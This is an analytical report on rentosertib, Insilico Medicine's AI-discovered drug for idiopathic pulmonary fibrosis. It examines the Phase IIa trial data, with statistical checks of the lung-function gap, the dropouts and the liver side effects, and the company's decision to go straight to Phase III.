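# Rentosertib's Phase III trial and its path to approval for pulmonary fibrosis

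## The disease, the drug and where testing stands

Rentosertib is an experimental oral drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs that has no known cause and mostly affects older adults. Its developer, the Hong Kong-listed biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, used artificial intelligence (AI) to discover it. One program ranked the enzyme that the drug blocks as a promising target, and another generated candidate molecules to block it. The drug is now in a Phase III trial, the kind of large, late-stage study that regulators normally rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug.

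The trial began well within the period forecast by Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*, which said around the turn of 2026 that rentosertib was "likely to enter a Phase 3 clinical trial in the next 18 months". The article quotes nobody for that estimate, so it appears to be Quartz's own. The forecast was fairly safe, because Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* had already reported, while Insilico was preparing its stock-market listing, that the company planned to take the drug directly into Phase III in China. TechCentral.ie's *AI-designed drug enters clinical trials*, published on 14 January 2026, wrongly reported that the drug was only then entering clinical testing. Insilico had already tested it in healthy volunteers and in 71 patients.

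Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase III trial on 7 July 2026, planning to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. In a release dated 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in the trial, named GENESIS-IPF-3. Even the first patient will not complete treatment until about September 2027, so there are no Phase III results yet. In the September headline, the company calls the study the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI, meaning software that produces new designs. That is plausible, since Chemistry World reported in 2025 that no AI-designed drug had ever reached Phase III. Chung (2026), in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, more cautiously places the drug among the most advanced candidates of its type.

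### The disease and how trials measure it

IPF is the most common scarring lung disease worldwide, according to Carriera, Lipsi and colleagues (2026), in *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Researchers do not fully understand how such scarring starts, but they know a good deal about how it continues. Dust, smoke or infection can injure the cells that line the air sacs, and some people inherit a greater vulnerability to that injury. The damaged cells release signalling proteins, most importantly transforming growth factor beta (TGF-β). These proteins attract fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, and turn them into myofibroblasts, which deposit too much collagen. The collagen stiffens the tissue, which activates more fibroblasts, so the scarring can continue long after the first injury. Less oxygen reaches the blood, patients become breathless, and the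 lungs may eventually fail.

Median survival without treatment is two to three years, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), in which Insilico's scientists and their collaborators described the drug's discovery. The company's July release gives two to four years from diagnosis. Survival varies widely between patients because the disease progresses at very different speeds. The approved antifibrotics, such as nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

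The number of people with IPF is less clear. Ren and colleagues cite 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year in the United States, which would be roughly 23,000 cases in a population of about 340 million. Quartz reports about 40,000 American deaths from the disease each year. Deaths cannot exceed new cases by that much for long, so either one figure is wrong or the two are based on different definitions of the disease.

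Most IPF trials follow the disease through forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air, in millilitres, that a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC falls as scarring spreads, because stiff lungs expand less and hold less air. The test is quick enough for clinics to repeat throughout a trial. Counting deaths would come closer to measuring what matters most to patients, but a trial that did so would usually need many more participants or a much longer follow-up. Regulators have also judged earlier drugs on FVC. In the main trials behind pirfenidone, nintedanib and the newer drug nerandomilast, FVC fell less on the drug than on placebo, according to Carriera and colleagues.

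FVC remains a stand-in for how patients feel and how long they live. Carriera and colleagues list the lack of endpoints beyond lung function, such as quality of life, as an unmet need in the field. Individual readings are also noisy, partly because they depend on how hard the patient blows. An adult's FVC is normally a few litres, and the differences at issue in IPF trials are often tens of millilitres. One person's change over a few weeks is therefore hard to interpret, so trials compare averages across groups.

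A second measure, the diffusing capacity of the lungs for carbon monoxide (DLCO), shows how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The patient breathes in a trace of carbon monoxide, holds the breath for about ten seconds and breathes out, and the equipment calculates how much crossed into the blood. Scarring thickens the barrier between air and blood, so DLCO can worsen in a patient whose FVC has barely changed.

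### TNIK and the making of the drug

Rentosertib blocks TNIK (TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase). A kinase is an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Earlier research had linked TNIK to several signalling routes that drive scarring, including TGF-β and Wnt, and to inflammation through the NF-κB route. One drug that blocks TNIK might therefore dampen several harmful signals together. Nintedanib also inhibits kinases, but it acts on a different family, the growth factor receptors. According to Ren and colleagues, nobody had studied TNIK as a drug target in IPF before.

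Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, identified TNIK as a target in 2019, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. Several algorithms scored genes using molecular data from IPF patients' tissue, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and the text of publications, grant applications and clinical trial records. The researchers restricted the search to kinases and receptor kinases, and filtered for novelty and for whether a small molecule could plausibly act on the target. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates.

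That ranking depends on filters that people chose. Insilico tested its method by training models on data from before a given date and checking whether they predicted the targets that drug companies later took up. But this test doesn't show whether the models can predict which targets will help patients, and Ren and colleagues note that proposed IPF targets have failed to yield effective therapies in the clinic. Tissue and laboratory work provided better support for the target. In data from individual cells, the *TNIK* gene was more active in scarred lungs than in unaffected ones, in cell types including myofibroblasts. Suppressing the gene in cultured lung cells also altered proteins involved in scarring.

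The company then used Chemistry42, its generative chemistry software, and published three-dimensional structures of TNIK to design a molecule that would fit the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, its source of phosphate. The researchers required each candidate to form a hydrogen bond at a specific point in the pocket and to carry a water-repelling part that would reach into a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a molecule that fills it is less likely to affect other kinases.

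Chemists then synthesised some of the proposed compounds and tested them. The first active ones bound TNIK tightly but were poor medicines because liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear drugs from the body, and they hardly dissolved. Further optimisation produced INS018_055, now named rentosertib, which reduced fibrosis in several mouse and rat models.

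In a panel of kinases, rentosertib inhibited TNIK most strongly, halving its activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar. It also inhibited other kinases, including a receptor for TGF-β, at higher concentrations that were still below 1 micromolar. Ren and colleagues describe this as an affinity for fibrosis-related kinases, which may well be useful. But it also means that a benefit in patients would not on its own prove that blocking TNIK was the cause.

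So "AI-designed" is a fair description, though people did some of the work. *The Weekly Inference*, a commentary from the law firm Steptoe, notes that Insilico's two patents on the drug name only human inventors. This doesn't show how much the software contributed, because a 2022 US ruling, *Thaler v. Vidal*, limits inventorship to natural persons.

Accounts of the speed also vary. Ren and colleagues report roughly 18 months from target discovery to choosing a preclinical candidate, the molecule that a company selects for the studies required before human testing. Gordon (2026), in *AI drug startup Insilico Medicine launches an AI ‘gym’*, applies the 18-month figure, which covers only the laboratory stage, to the whole process of reaching clinical trials. Quartz reports that this process took less than two years. Springer Nature Research Communities reports just under 30 months from the first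 hypothesis to success in Phase I.

### The phases of testing

Phase I trials examine a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and clears it, usually in small groups of healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit in patients. Developers often divide this phase into a small exploratory trial (IIa) and a larger one to settle the dose (IIb). Phase III trials test whether the drug works, in enough patients to give a dependable answer. According to Chemistry World, Phase I costs a few million dollars, Phase II around $45 million and Phase III hundreds of millions. The magazine also reports that Phase III can last three to four years and has about a 55% likelihood of success.

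Rentosertib's main Phase I trial enrolled 78 healthy participants, and the drug was safe and tolerable enough to continue testing. A separate Phase I trial in China gave comparable results. Trials in healthy people cannot show whether a drug slows scarring, so the first test of benefit was GENESIS-IPF, a 12-week Phase IIa trial in 71 Chinese patients. Average FVC rose at the highest once-daily dose and fell on placebo.

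Four features of trial design determine how much weight such a comparison can bear:

- **Randomisation** means that chance decides which patients receive the drug. In a disease as variable as IPF, this guards against one group starting out with more of the fast decliners, though in a small trial it can still happen by bad luck.
- **A placebo** is a dummy treatment that looks like the drug. The placebo group shows what would have happened to similar patients without it.
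- **Blinding** keeps people from knowing who is taking what. In a double-blind trial neither the patients nor the investigators know, which matters for a breathing test that depends on effort and encouragement.
- **The primary endpoint** is the one outcome, fixed in advance, on which the trial succeeds or fails. Trials measure many things, some of which will look favourable by luck, and a sponsor that could choose among them afterwards would nearly always find a success. In GENESIS-IPF the primary endpoint concerned safety, so the FVC result was a secondary finding.

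### What the AI origin can and cannot establish

There is some evidence that AI-discovered molecules do well in early trials. In an analysis led by Chris Meier of Boston Consulting Group and described in Chemistry World, 80 to 90% of them succeeded in Phase I, against a historical average of around 66%. Andreas Bender, who works on machine learning in medicine, suggests this is because many of these drugs act on familiar targets whose safety researchers already understand. That explanation doesn't fit rentosertib well, because its target, TNIK, was new to IPF. For the same reason, there were no results from earlier TNIK drugs in IPF patients that could support rentosertib.

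Success in Phase I depends mostly on safety. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe told Chemistry World that Insilico used machine learning to try to speed up the early stages, after which its scientists "stand up and take their chances like the rest of us". A commentary in Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF* suggests, however, that choosing targets this way could give drugs a much higher chance of approval. One drug in an unfinished Phase III trial cannot show that the odds have changed, and the commentary acknowledges several late-stage failures in IPF over the past decade.

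In Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and chief executive, called the completed Phase IIa trial "one of the first real-world validations" of a fully AI-driven discovery process. This is true of finding a target and making a drug that people can take, but the drug's AI origin is not evidence for or against its helping them. At the July press briefing, reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Zhavoronkov said rentosertib would be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care" and show an effect on the disease itself. Outperforming the standard of care is more than the trial requires, since a comparison with placebo can show that a drug works without showing that it works better than the drugs patients already have.

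## What the Phase IIa trial showed

The small GENESIS-IPF trial was the first to test whether rentosertib helps people with IPF. Investigators at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. The first patient joined in June 2023 and the last finished in August 2024, according to the registry record republished on the website Syfrah. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

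### Who took part and what the investigators measured

The trial's entry on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* (2023), sets out who could join. Patients had to be at least 40 years old, with an FVC of at least 40% of the value expected in a healthy person and a DLCO between 25% and 80% of the expected value. They also had to blow out more than 70% of a full breath in the first second, which excludes most people who have blocked airways in addition to scarred lungs. Anyone whose disease had suddenly flared up in the previous four months could not take part, so the patients were fairly stable. They could keep taking pirfenidone or nintedanib (their "background treatment") if the regimen had been stable for more than eight weeks.

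For the primary endpoint, investigators worked out what share of each group had a treatment-emergent adverse event, meaning any medical problem that began or worsened after the first dose, whatever its cause. All measures of benefit were secondary endpoints. Those listed in the registry entry in April 2024 included FVC, DLCO, a cough questionnaire, the distance a patient could walk in six minutes, and the number of acute flare-ups.

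By December 2025 the record on Syfrah listed only four secondary outcomes, all measures of the change in FVC. Insilico may have moved the others to a different category, since it did release the cough results. But neither of the company's two announcements of the results includes figures for DLCO, walking distance or flare-ups. The DLCO result would be particularly useful, because a drug that really reduced scarring might be expected to improve gas transfer as well as lung volume.

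### Lung function and cough

In its June 2025 release, Insilico Medicine reported that average FVC rose by 98.4 mL over the 12 weeks in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The treatment difference, the average change on the drug minus that on placebo, is therefore 118.7 mL. The company called the improvement dose-dependent, though neither announcement gives averages for the two 30 mg groups.

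The missing averages matter because 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day give the same total daily dose. If the 60 mg group did clearly better than the twice-daily group, the total dose cannot be the reason. The difference might be due to chance, or to the higher peak level of the drug in the blood that a single large dose produces.

The cough results have the same problem. GEN's *Insilico plans pivotal trial for AI-based IPF candidate* reports a two-point improvement over placebo on the Leicester Cough Questionnaire in the 60 mg group, and no meaningful improvement in either 30 mg group. The questionnaire's total score runs from 3 to 21, and higher is better. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), by Peking Union Medical College Hospital (PUMCH), which led the trial, describes the two-point improvement as a gain in quality of life. But according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy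 for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" because the results varied so much between groups.

A rise in FVC is unusual in IPF. When the first results came out in November 2024, the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said they suggested that the drug could "stop or even reverse" the disease, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. But FVC can rise without any scar tissue disappearing. A patient who coughs less may manage a longer, harder breath, and reduced inflammation could also free some lung volume. The registry entry listed no lung scans among the outcomes, so the trial was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. In the June 2025 release, Xu was more cautious, noting that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the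 findings.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The 118.7 mL difference is more convincing if FVC changes vary little from patient to patient. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation. When it is large, two small groups can have quite different averages by chance, even if the drug does nothing.

The standard error measures how far the treatment difference is likely to stray by luck. If the changes in both groups have the same standard deviation, *s*, the standard error for groups of 18 and 17 patients is

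*s* × √(1/18 + 1/17) ≈ 0.34 × *s*

By convention, researchers consider a difference of about two standard errors or more unlikely to be due to chance. The 118.7 mL gap meets this threshold only if its standard error is no more than about 59 mL, which requires *s* to be below about 176 mL. The table shows the result for several possible values of *s*.

| Standard deviation of FVC change | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Range of two standard errors either side |
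|---|---|---|---|
| 105 mL | 36 mL | 3.3 | 48 to 190 mL |
| 150 mL | 51 mL | 2.3 | 17 to 220 mL |
| 176 mL | 60 mL | 2.0 | about 0 to 238 mL |
| 230 mL | 78 mL | 1.5 | −37 to 274 mL |

Another IPF trial gives some idea of which row is realistic. ELEVATE-IPF compared deupirfenidone, a modified form of pirfenidone, with both pirfenidone and placebo over 26 weeks. ConsultantLive's *Deupirfenidone slows FVC decline phase 2b IPF* reports a difference of 60.9 mL between pirfenidone and placebo (95% confidence interval −18.3 to 140.0 mL), which implies a standard error of about 40 mL. Healio's *Deupirfenidone reduces FVC decline, well tolerated in IPF at 26 weeks* (2024) reports 63 patients on pirfenidone and 65 on placebo. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 230 mL.

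Changes over 12 weeks should vary less than changes over 26, because patients have had less time to diverge. The standard deviation at 12 weeks would be about 105 mL (12/26 of the later figure) if all the variation came from patients declining at different steady rates. It would stay at 230 mL if all the variation came from measurement error, which doesn't grow with time. The actual figure is probably between the two, and 176 mL is near the middle of that range. This comparison therefore can't establish whether the gap passes the usual test, only that it is close to the cutoff.

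The headline result also calls for caution because it comes from the best-performing of the three doses Insilico tested. With a standard deviation of 176 mL, the best of three doses would beat placebo by about 35 mL on average even if none of them worked. This is less of a concern than if the investigators had picked a group at random, because the 60 mg group received the largest single dose and so was a natural one to watch. But the trial was not designed to give a firm answer on FVC.

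Other developers have run larger early trials. *Phase 2 study design and analysis approach for BBT-877* describes a 24-week trial of another experimental IPF drug, with about 120 patients to be split equally between one dose and placebo. With about 60 patients in each group, the standard error would be 0.18 times the standard deviation, just over half that in GENESIS-IPF.

### A placebo figure that changed

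In November 2024, Insilico Medicine's *A Phase 2 Readout Generates Excitement* (2024) reported an average decline of 62.3 mL on placebo, compared with the 20.3 mL published later. The figure for the 60 mg group was the same in both announcements, so the treatment difference shrank from 160.7 mL to 118.7 mL. The June 2025 release does not explain the change.

A chart caption in that release suggests a possible reason. One of the company's analyses left out two patients, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once a day, whose FVC differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. Scarring is very unlikely to change FVC that much so quickly, so at least one of each patient's two readings was probably wrong. If the starting value was far too low, the patient would later appear to have improved greatly.

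The arithmetic fits this explanation. If 17 placebo patients had an average change of −20.3 mL, and removing one moves the average to −62.3 mL, that patient's FVC must have risen by about 650 mL. This is an inference, and a different way of handling missing readings could also have moved the average. If the explanation is right, Insilico first announced the version more favourable to the drug and later gave prominence to the stricter version that included every patient.

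There is a reasonable case for leaving such a patient out, since a change measured from a false starting point means nothing. But including or excluding one doubtful breathing test could decide whether the result looks weak or strong. A single rise of 650 mL would put the placebo group's standard deviation at 173 mL or more, even if the other 16 patients had all changed by the same amount. If everyone else's changes had a standard deviation of 150 mL, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors with the patient included and about 3.1 without. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Insilico told the registry that it does not plan to share data on individual patients.

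### Why 12 weeks is too short

Doctors want an IPF drug to slow the loss of lung function over years, but patients lose very little in 12 weeks. Placebo patients in ELEVATE-IPF lost 112.5 mL in 26 weeks, according to Healio, or about 52 mL per 12 weeks if the decline was steady. A drug that halved this rate would preserve about 26 mL in 12 weeks. That is less than one standard error in every row of the table, so a trial the size of GENESIS-IPF would usually miss it. The ELEVATE-IPF patients were not taking any other antifibrotic. Many GENESIS-IPF patients may be taking one, which should make both the decline and the amount preserved smaller.

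Slower scarring therefore cannot explain most of the reported benefit. By this estimate, a drug that stopped the decline completely would prevent a loss of only about 52 mL, and the reported gap is more than twice that. Most of the gap comes from the 98.4 mL rise in patients on the drug, which is either a real improvement within three months or partly the result of chance and measurement error.

Even if the early improvement is real, it does not establish how fast FVC would decline over a year of treatment. FVC could rise by 100 mL in the first weeks and then fall as fast as before, which would still help patients but would not be a lasting slowdown. The trial does not support projecting the 12-week gap over a full year, which would give a difference of more than 500 mL. Investigators would need to measure the same patients repeatedly for much longer to distinguish an early gain from a slower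 decline.

An early effect can also disappear. HCPLive (2026) reported on a trial of another drug, pamufetinib, in 243 patients with related scarring lung diseases. At the 100 mg dose, the drug held back the decline in FVC until week 10, but the effect reversed between weeks 16 and 26. By the end, patients on that dose had lost 157.8 mL, compared with 63.6 mL for those who stayed on nintedanib or pirfenidone. A 12-week trial would have ended before the reversal. Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) write in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* that short-term stand-in measures may not reliably capture a drug's long-term effect on the disease.

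### With and without background treatment

The benefit seems to have been concentrated in patients who were not taking another antifibrotic. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that FVC rose by 187.8 mL in this subgroup, nearly twice the average for the whole 60 mg group. If the 187.8 mL figure is for patients in the 60 mg group, and half of that group's 18 patients were taking no other antifibrotic, the other half gained only about 9 mL on average.

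Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist at TherapeutAix who was not involved in the trial, told Drug Discovery News that before a larger trial "I'd want to explain why they're not seeing additivity", meaning an extra benefit from taking rentosertib on top of nintedanib or pirfenidone. The older drugs may have already achieved much of what rentosertib could do, because different signals that drive scarring can act on the same cells. Patients on nintedanib also had more side effects, so some may have taken less rentosertib.

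The pattern may also not be real. If the 60 mg and placebo groups were each split in half, each half would have about nine patients, and the standard error for comparing the drug's effect between the two subgroups would be twice that of the trial's main comparison. If the standard deviation is 176 mL, the effects would have to differ by nearly 240 mL to reach two standard errors. The trial is therefore too small to show that rentosertib adds no benefit to existing drugs, and the 187.8 mL figure is weak evidence that it works especially well alone. Cruwys's question still matters to patients, many of whom will already be taking an antifibrotic.

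### Harms and dropouts

Insilico reported similar rates of adverse events in all four groups and concluded that the trial had met its primary endpoint. But this measure counts patients with a cold the same as patients with liver damage, so groups with equal rates can have quite different harms. Groups of 17 or 18 patients are also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Fierce Biotech reported that the most common drug-related side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each at 14.8%, which is 8 of the 54 patients who took rentosertib. Most drug-related events were mild or moderate, according to the company, and all adverse events resolved after patients stopped treatment. Novara and colleagues also mention low potassium, which diarrhoea can cause.

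The liver findings are the main concern. Buntz reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of "liver injury or dysfunction", four of whom were also taking nintedanib. If all seven were on rentosertib, that would be 13% of those who took it. Novara and colleagues note that nintedanib and pirfenidone can also disturb liver function and cause diarrhoea, so the background drug may have caused some of the problems or made rentosertib harder to tolerate. Nintedanib cannot explain all seven cases, because three of the patients were not taking it, though they may have been taking pirfenidone. The trial had too few patients on each combination to show whether either older drug worsens rentosertib's effect on the liver.

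At 60 mg, the highest once-daily dose, 12 of the 18 patients completed the course, compared with 88% (15 of 17) on placebo. If the drug had no effect on dropout, a difference at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Still, the difference is in the direction expected from a drug with liver and bowel side effects, and it appeared within 12 weeks, whereas patients might take the drug for years.

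Dropouts also make the FVC result harder to interpret. In one analysis Insilico used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing reading several times with plausible values predicted from other patients' data. The company assumed the data were "missing at random", meaning that patients with missing readings would have fared much like those with similar recorded data who stayed. That assumption may be wrong if people left because the drug was harming them.

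If the 98.4 mL average came only from the 12 patients who finished, and the other six would have done no better than the placebo group, the average for all 18 would be about 59 mL. The treatment difference would then fall from 118.7 mL to about 79 mL. The true effect of the dropouts is probably smaller, because patients who stop taking a drug can still come back for the final breathing test.

Serious adverse events related to treatment were infrequent and occurred at comparable rates across the groups, according to the paper, and PUMCH's account describes no serious safety issues. These findings are reassuring about common severe harms but not about rare ones. If a drug caused severe liver injury in one patient in 100, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no case among 54 people. The paper lists the small groups and short follow-up as limitations, along with the fact that all the patients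 lived in China and were of similar ethnic background.

### Blood proteins and the ageing clocks

The investigators also took blood samples during the trial to look for signs of how the drug was working. Insilico reported that three proteins linked to scarring fell significantly in the high-dose group: COL1A1, a building block of the main collagen in scars; FAP, an enzyme found on activated fibroblasts; and MMP10, which helps remodel the tissue around cells. IL-10, a signal that dampens inflammation, rose. These changes varied with dose and time and correlated with improvements in FVC.

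This pattern is consistent with a drug that reduces scarring, and blood protein levels, unlike breathing tests, do not depend on how hard a patient blows. The findings therefore make a real biological effect somewhat more likely. They cannot show that the protein changes caused the change in breathing, because proteins in the blood come from many organs, and a patient whose lungs improve for any reason may have lower levels of scarring proteins.

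Insilico said the analysis "further validated" TNIK as the mechanism. That claim is too strong, because rentosertib also inhibits the TGF-β receptor, and blocking that receptor could lower some of the same proteins.

In 2026 the company used the trial's blood samples in a *Nature Biotechnology* study of whether rentosertib affects ageing. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that 42 of the 71 patients had agreed to the protein profiling and gave samples at the start and after two, four and 12 weeks. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins and scored them with six "ageing clocks" built by different groups using different methods. An ageing clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's biological age, in this case from blood proteins. Its builders fit it to data from many people to find combinations of proteins that track age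 or age-related risks.

According to Insilico, rentosertib lowered these markers of biological age. It is hard to tell from these patients whether the drug affected ageing or only their disease, because scarring and inflammation alter many of the proteins that also change with age. A drug that eased the disease could lower a clock's estimate without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Agreement between the six clocks would help rule out a quirk in one of them, but they all used the same blood samples, so they are not six independent tests.

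The sample here is also small. If the 42 patients were spread evenly, each of the four groups would have only 10 or 11, and those who agreed to give samples may have differed from those who did not. If researchers tested each of the 2,841 proteins separately and made no correction, about 140 would cross the usual threshold for significance by chance. Clocks reduce that problem by combining many proteins into one score, but they do not remove the uncertainty of having so few patients.

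Zhavoronkov's claim in the title of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* is fairly modest. He writes that adding the clocks "supports simultaneous geroprotective assessment", which means that researchers can look for effects on ageing while they test a drug for something else. That seems reasonable, but his comments to the press were much bolder and included the prospect of adding three years to everyone's life. The trial provides no evidence on whether rentosertib would lengthen a healthy person's life, because no one in GENESIS-IPF was healthy and nobody took the drug for longer than 12 weeks.

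## The decision to go straight to Phase III

Insilico originally planned to follow Phase IIa with a Phase IIb trial. When the first Phase IIa results came out in November 2024, Zhavoronkov told GEN that the next trial would be global, with about 90 patients in each of three groups and more than 12 weeks of treatment. He thought it could start by the second half of 2025 and might be "pivotal", meaning that regulators could accept it as the main evidence for approval. By May 2025 the plan had changed. Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, proposed a Phase III trial in China and a combined Phase IIb/III trial in the United States. Only the Chinese trial has gone ahead.

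Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, explained the change on an August results call (Insilico Medicine, 2026). He said the Center for Drug Evaluation (CDE), the arm of China's drug regulator that reviews trial applications, let the company skip Phase IIb because of the drug's "remarkable efficacy". He argued that most rival drugs only slow the loss of lung function, whereas patients on rentosertib improved within three months. This is the company's account of the regulator's reasoning, and permission to run a trial does not mean the regulator has found that the drug works.

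The evidence is also weaker than "remarkable" suggests. Carriera and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the two FVC averages in GENESIS-IPF of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. These imply that the 118.7 mL gap between the averages has a standard error of 61 to 66 mL. The gap is therefore 1.8 or 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two, and the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 245 mL.

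### What a Phase IIb trial would have settled

By going straight to Phase III, Insilico mainly gave up a proper search for the best dose, which Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists among the purposes of Phase II. GENESIS-IPF was too small to rank its three regimens. A 40 mg dose might work as well as 60 mg with fewer liver problems, or 90 mg might work better. Phase III cannot test these possibilities because it has only two groups, once-daily rentosertib and placebo, according to Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能首款AI药物进入III期临床研究* (2026).

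A useful drug can fail in Phase III if its developer chooses the wrong dose. A 26-week Phase II trial tested two doses of admilparant, which blocks a receptor involved in scarring. Carriera and colleagues report that IPF patients on 30 mg lost 2.8% of predicted FVC, about the same as the 2.7% on placebo, while those on 60 mg lost only 1.2%. A developer that had taken only the 30 mg dose into Phase III would probably have concluded that the drug didn't work.

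A higher dose is not always more effective, either. In a 12-week trial of zelasudil, another experimental IPF drug, the lower dose preserved 58 mL of FVC compared with placebo, and the higher dose only 16 mL. Carriera and colleagues suggest that moderate inhibition of the drug's target may work best. But the trial had only 48 patients, so chance is at least as good an explanation, and distinguishing between the two would take a larger dose-finding trial.

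A Phase IIb trial also gives a better estimate of how large the benefit is, which the developer needs in order to decide how many patients to recruit for Phase III. Suppose Insilico had run the trial it described in 2024, with 90 patients per group and 26 weeks of treatment. If FVC changes varied as much as in ELEVATE-IPF (a standard deviation of about 230 mL), the standard error for comparing one dose with placebo would have been

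230 mL × √(1/90 + 1/90) ≈ 34 mL

The trial would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in GENESIS-IPF, which would be about 3.5 standard errors. If it had measured a difference of 40 mL instead, Insilico would have known to run a much bigger Phase III trial or not to run one at all.

The company would also have learned more about safety from longer treatment. BMS-986020, an earlier drug of the same type as admilparant, significantly slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks at its higher dose, but its developer abandoned it because patients had raised liver enzymes and inflamed gallbladders. Rentosertib's liver findings appeared within 12 weeks, and nobody yet knows whether they become more common after six months or whether a lower dose would avoid them.

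Finally, a Phase IIb trial could have addressed Cruwys's question about how rentosertib works alongside nintedanib and pirfenidone. He told Drug Discovery News that a drug that adds no benefit to the existing ones would struggle commercially, because those two are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper.

### The options after Phase IIa

The conventional next step was a separate dose-finding trial, and other developers with similarly limited evidence have taken it. Taladegib, which blocks the Hedgehog signalling pathway, had a 12-week trial in 41 patients. FVC rose by 1.9% of the predicted value on the drug and fell by 1.3% on placebo. Taladegib is now in a six-month Phase IIb trial that compares doses. Buloxibutid, which activates a protective receptor in the lung, had a trial in 52 patients with no placebo group. Its developer then began a 52-week Phase IIb trial comparing two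 doses with placebo in 270 patients, almost the same design that Insilico dropped.

Such a trial can also end a project before Phase III. Fierce Biotech reported in 2024 that Amgen had discontinued an IPF drug after it missed every primary and secondary endpoint in a Phase II trial that measured FVC at 52 weeks.

The drawback of running a Phase IIb trial first is the delay. Proffitt reports that Insilico expects to enrol the last Phase III patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. With the first patient treated in September 2026, that means recruiting 320 people in about 26 months, or about 12 a month. At the same pace, a 270-patient Phase IIb trial would need 22 months to recruit and another six to 12 months to treat the last patient. With time for analysis, Phase III would start around three years later and approval would slip to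 about 2033. If the drug works, many people who have IPF today would die before it was approved.

Insilico also has few other ways to save time at this stage, because designing a drug with AI doesn't shorten the time needed to recruit and treat patients. At the July press briefing, Zhavoronkov said that AI speeds up the work until a company has a candidate molecule, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

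A combined Phase IIb/III trial would recover some of the lost time. Investigators first compare several doses with placebo, then drop the weaker ones and continue with the best. There is no gap between trials, and patients from the first stage can count towards the final result, provided that the analysis accounts for the dose having been chosen partway through. The design also lets investigators answer the dose question at least partly. However, the sponsor has to commit to a larger and more complicated trial from the start, and some patients receive doses that are later dropped.

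Going directly to Phase III is the quickest route, and normally the riskiest. Chemistry World reports that Phase II typically costs around $45 million and Phase III hundreds of millions. With a Phase III cost of $200 million, for example, running Phase II first would save money on average if it had more than about a 23% chance of stopping a bad drug.

That calculation looks different for rentosertib because its Phase III trial is small. It will enrol 320 patients, only 50 more than the Phase IIb trial that Insilico had planned. Running the smaller trial first would have saved little money and spared few patients if the drug doesn't work, and Insilico would have had to pay for both trials if it does. This is a better argument for the company's choice than the one Ren gave, since it doesn't depend on the Phase IIa result being remarkable. In effect, Insilico is running a trial about the size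 of its planned Phase IIb that could also support an application for approval.

The drawback is that the trial tests only one regimen. If it fails, Insilico may not be able to tell whether the drug is ineffective, the dose was wrong or the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A three-group trial would have made the first two explanations easier to separate. If the trial succeeds, doctors still won't know whether a lower dose would have been enough.

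Insilico did not need a partner to pay for the trial and can afford for it to fail. The company had $584.8 million in cash and similar reserves at the end of June 2026 and had just reported its first half-year profit.

### Why Insilico kept the drug

Licensing rentosertib would have been a natural choice, because Insilico makes most of its money from licensing. In 2023 the American company Exelixis paid Insilico $80 million upfront for a cancer drug that had just entered Phase I, and agreed to pay up to $875 million more if the drug reached development and sales targets, plus royalties. A large partner could have paid for a dose-finding trial of rentosertib and then a Phase III trial in several countries, and would have shared the loss if the drug failed.

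But the headline values of such deals overstate what a seller can count on. By August 2026 Insilico had signed agreements worth about $11 billion, but it had received $308 million of that, less than 3%, by the end of June. The rest depends on drugs, most of which still need years of testing.

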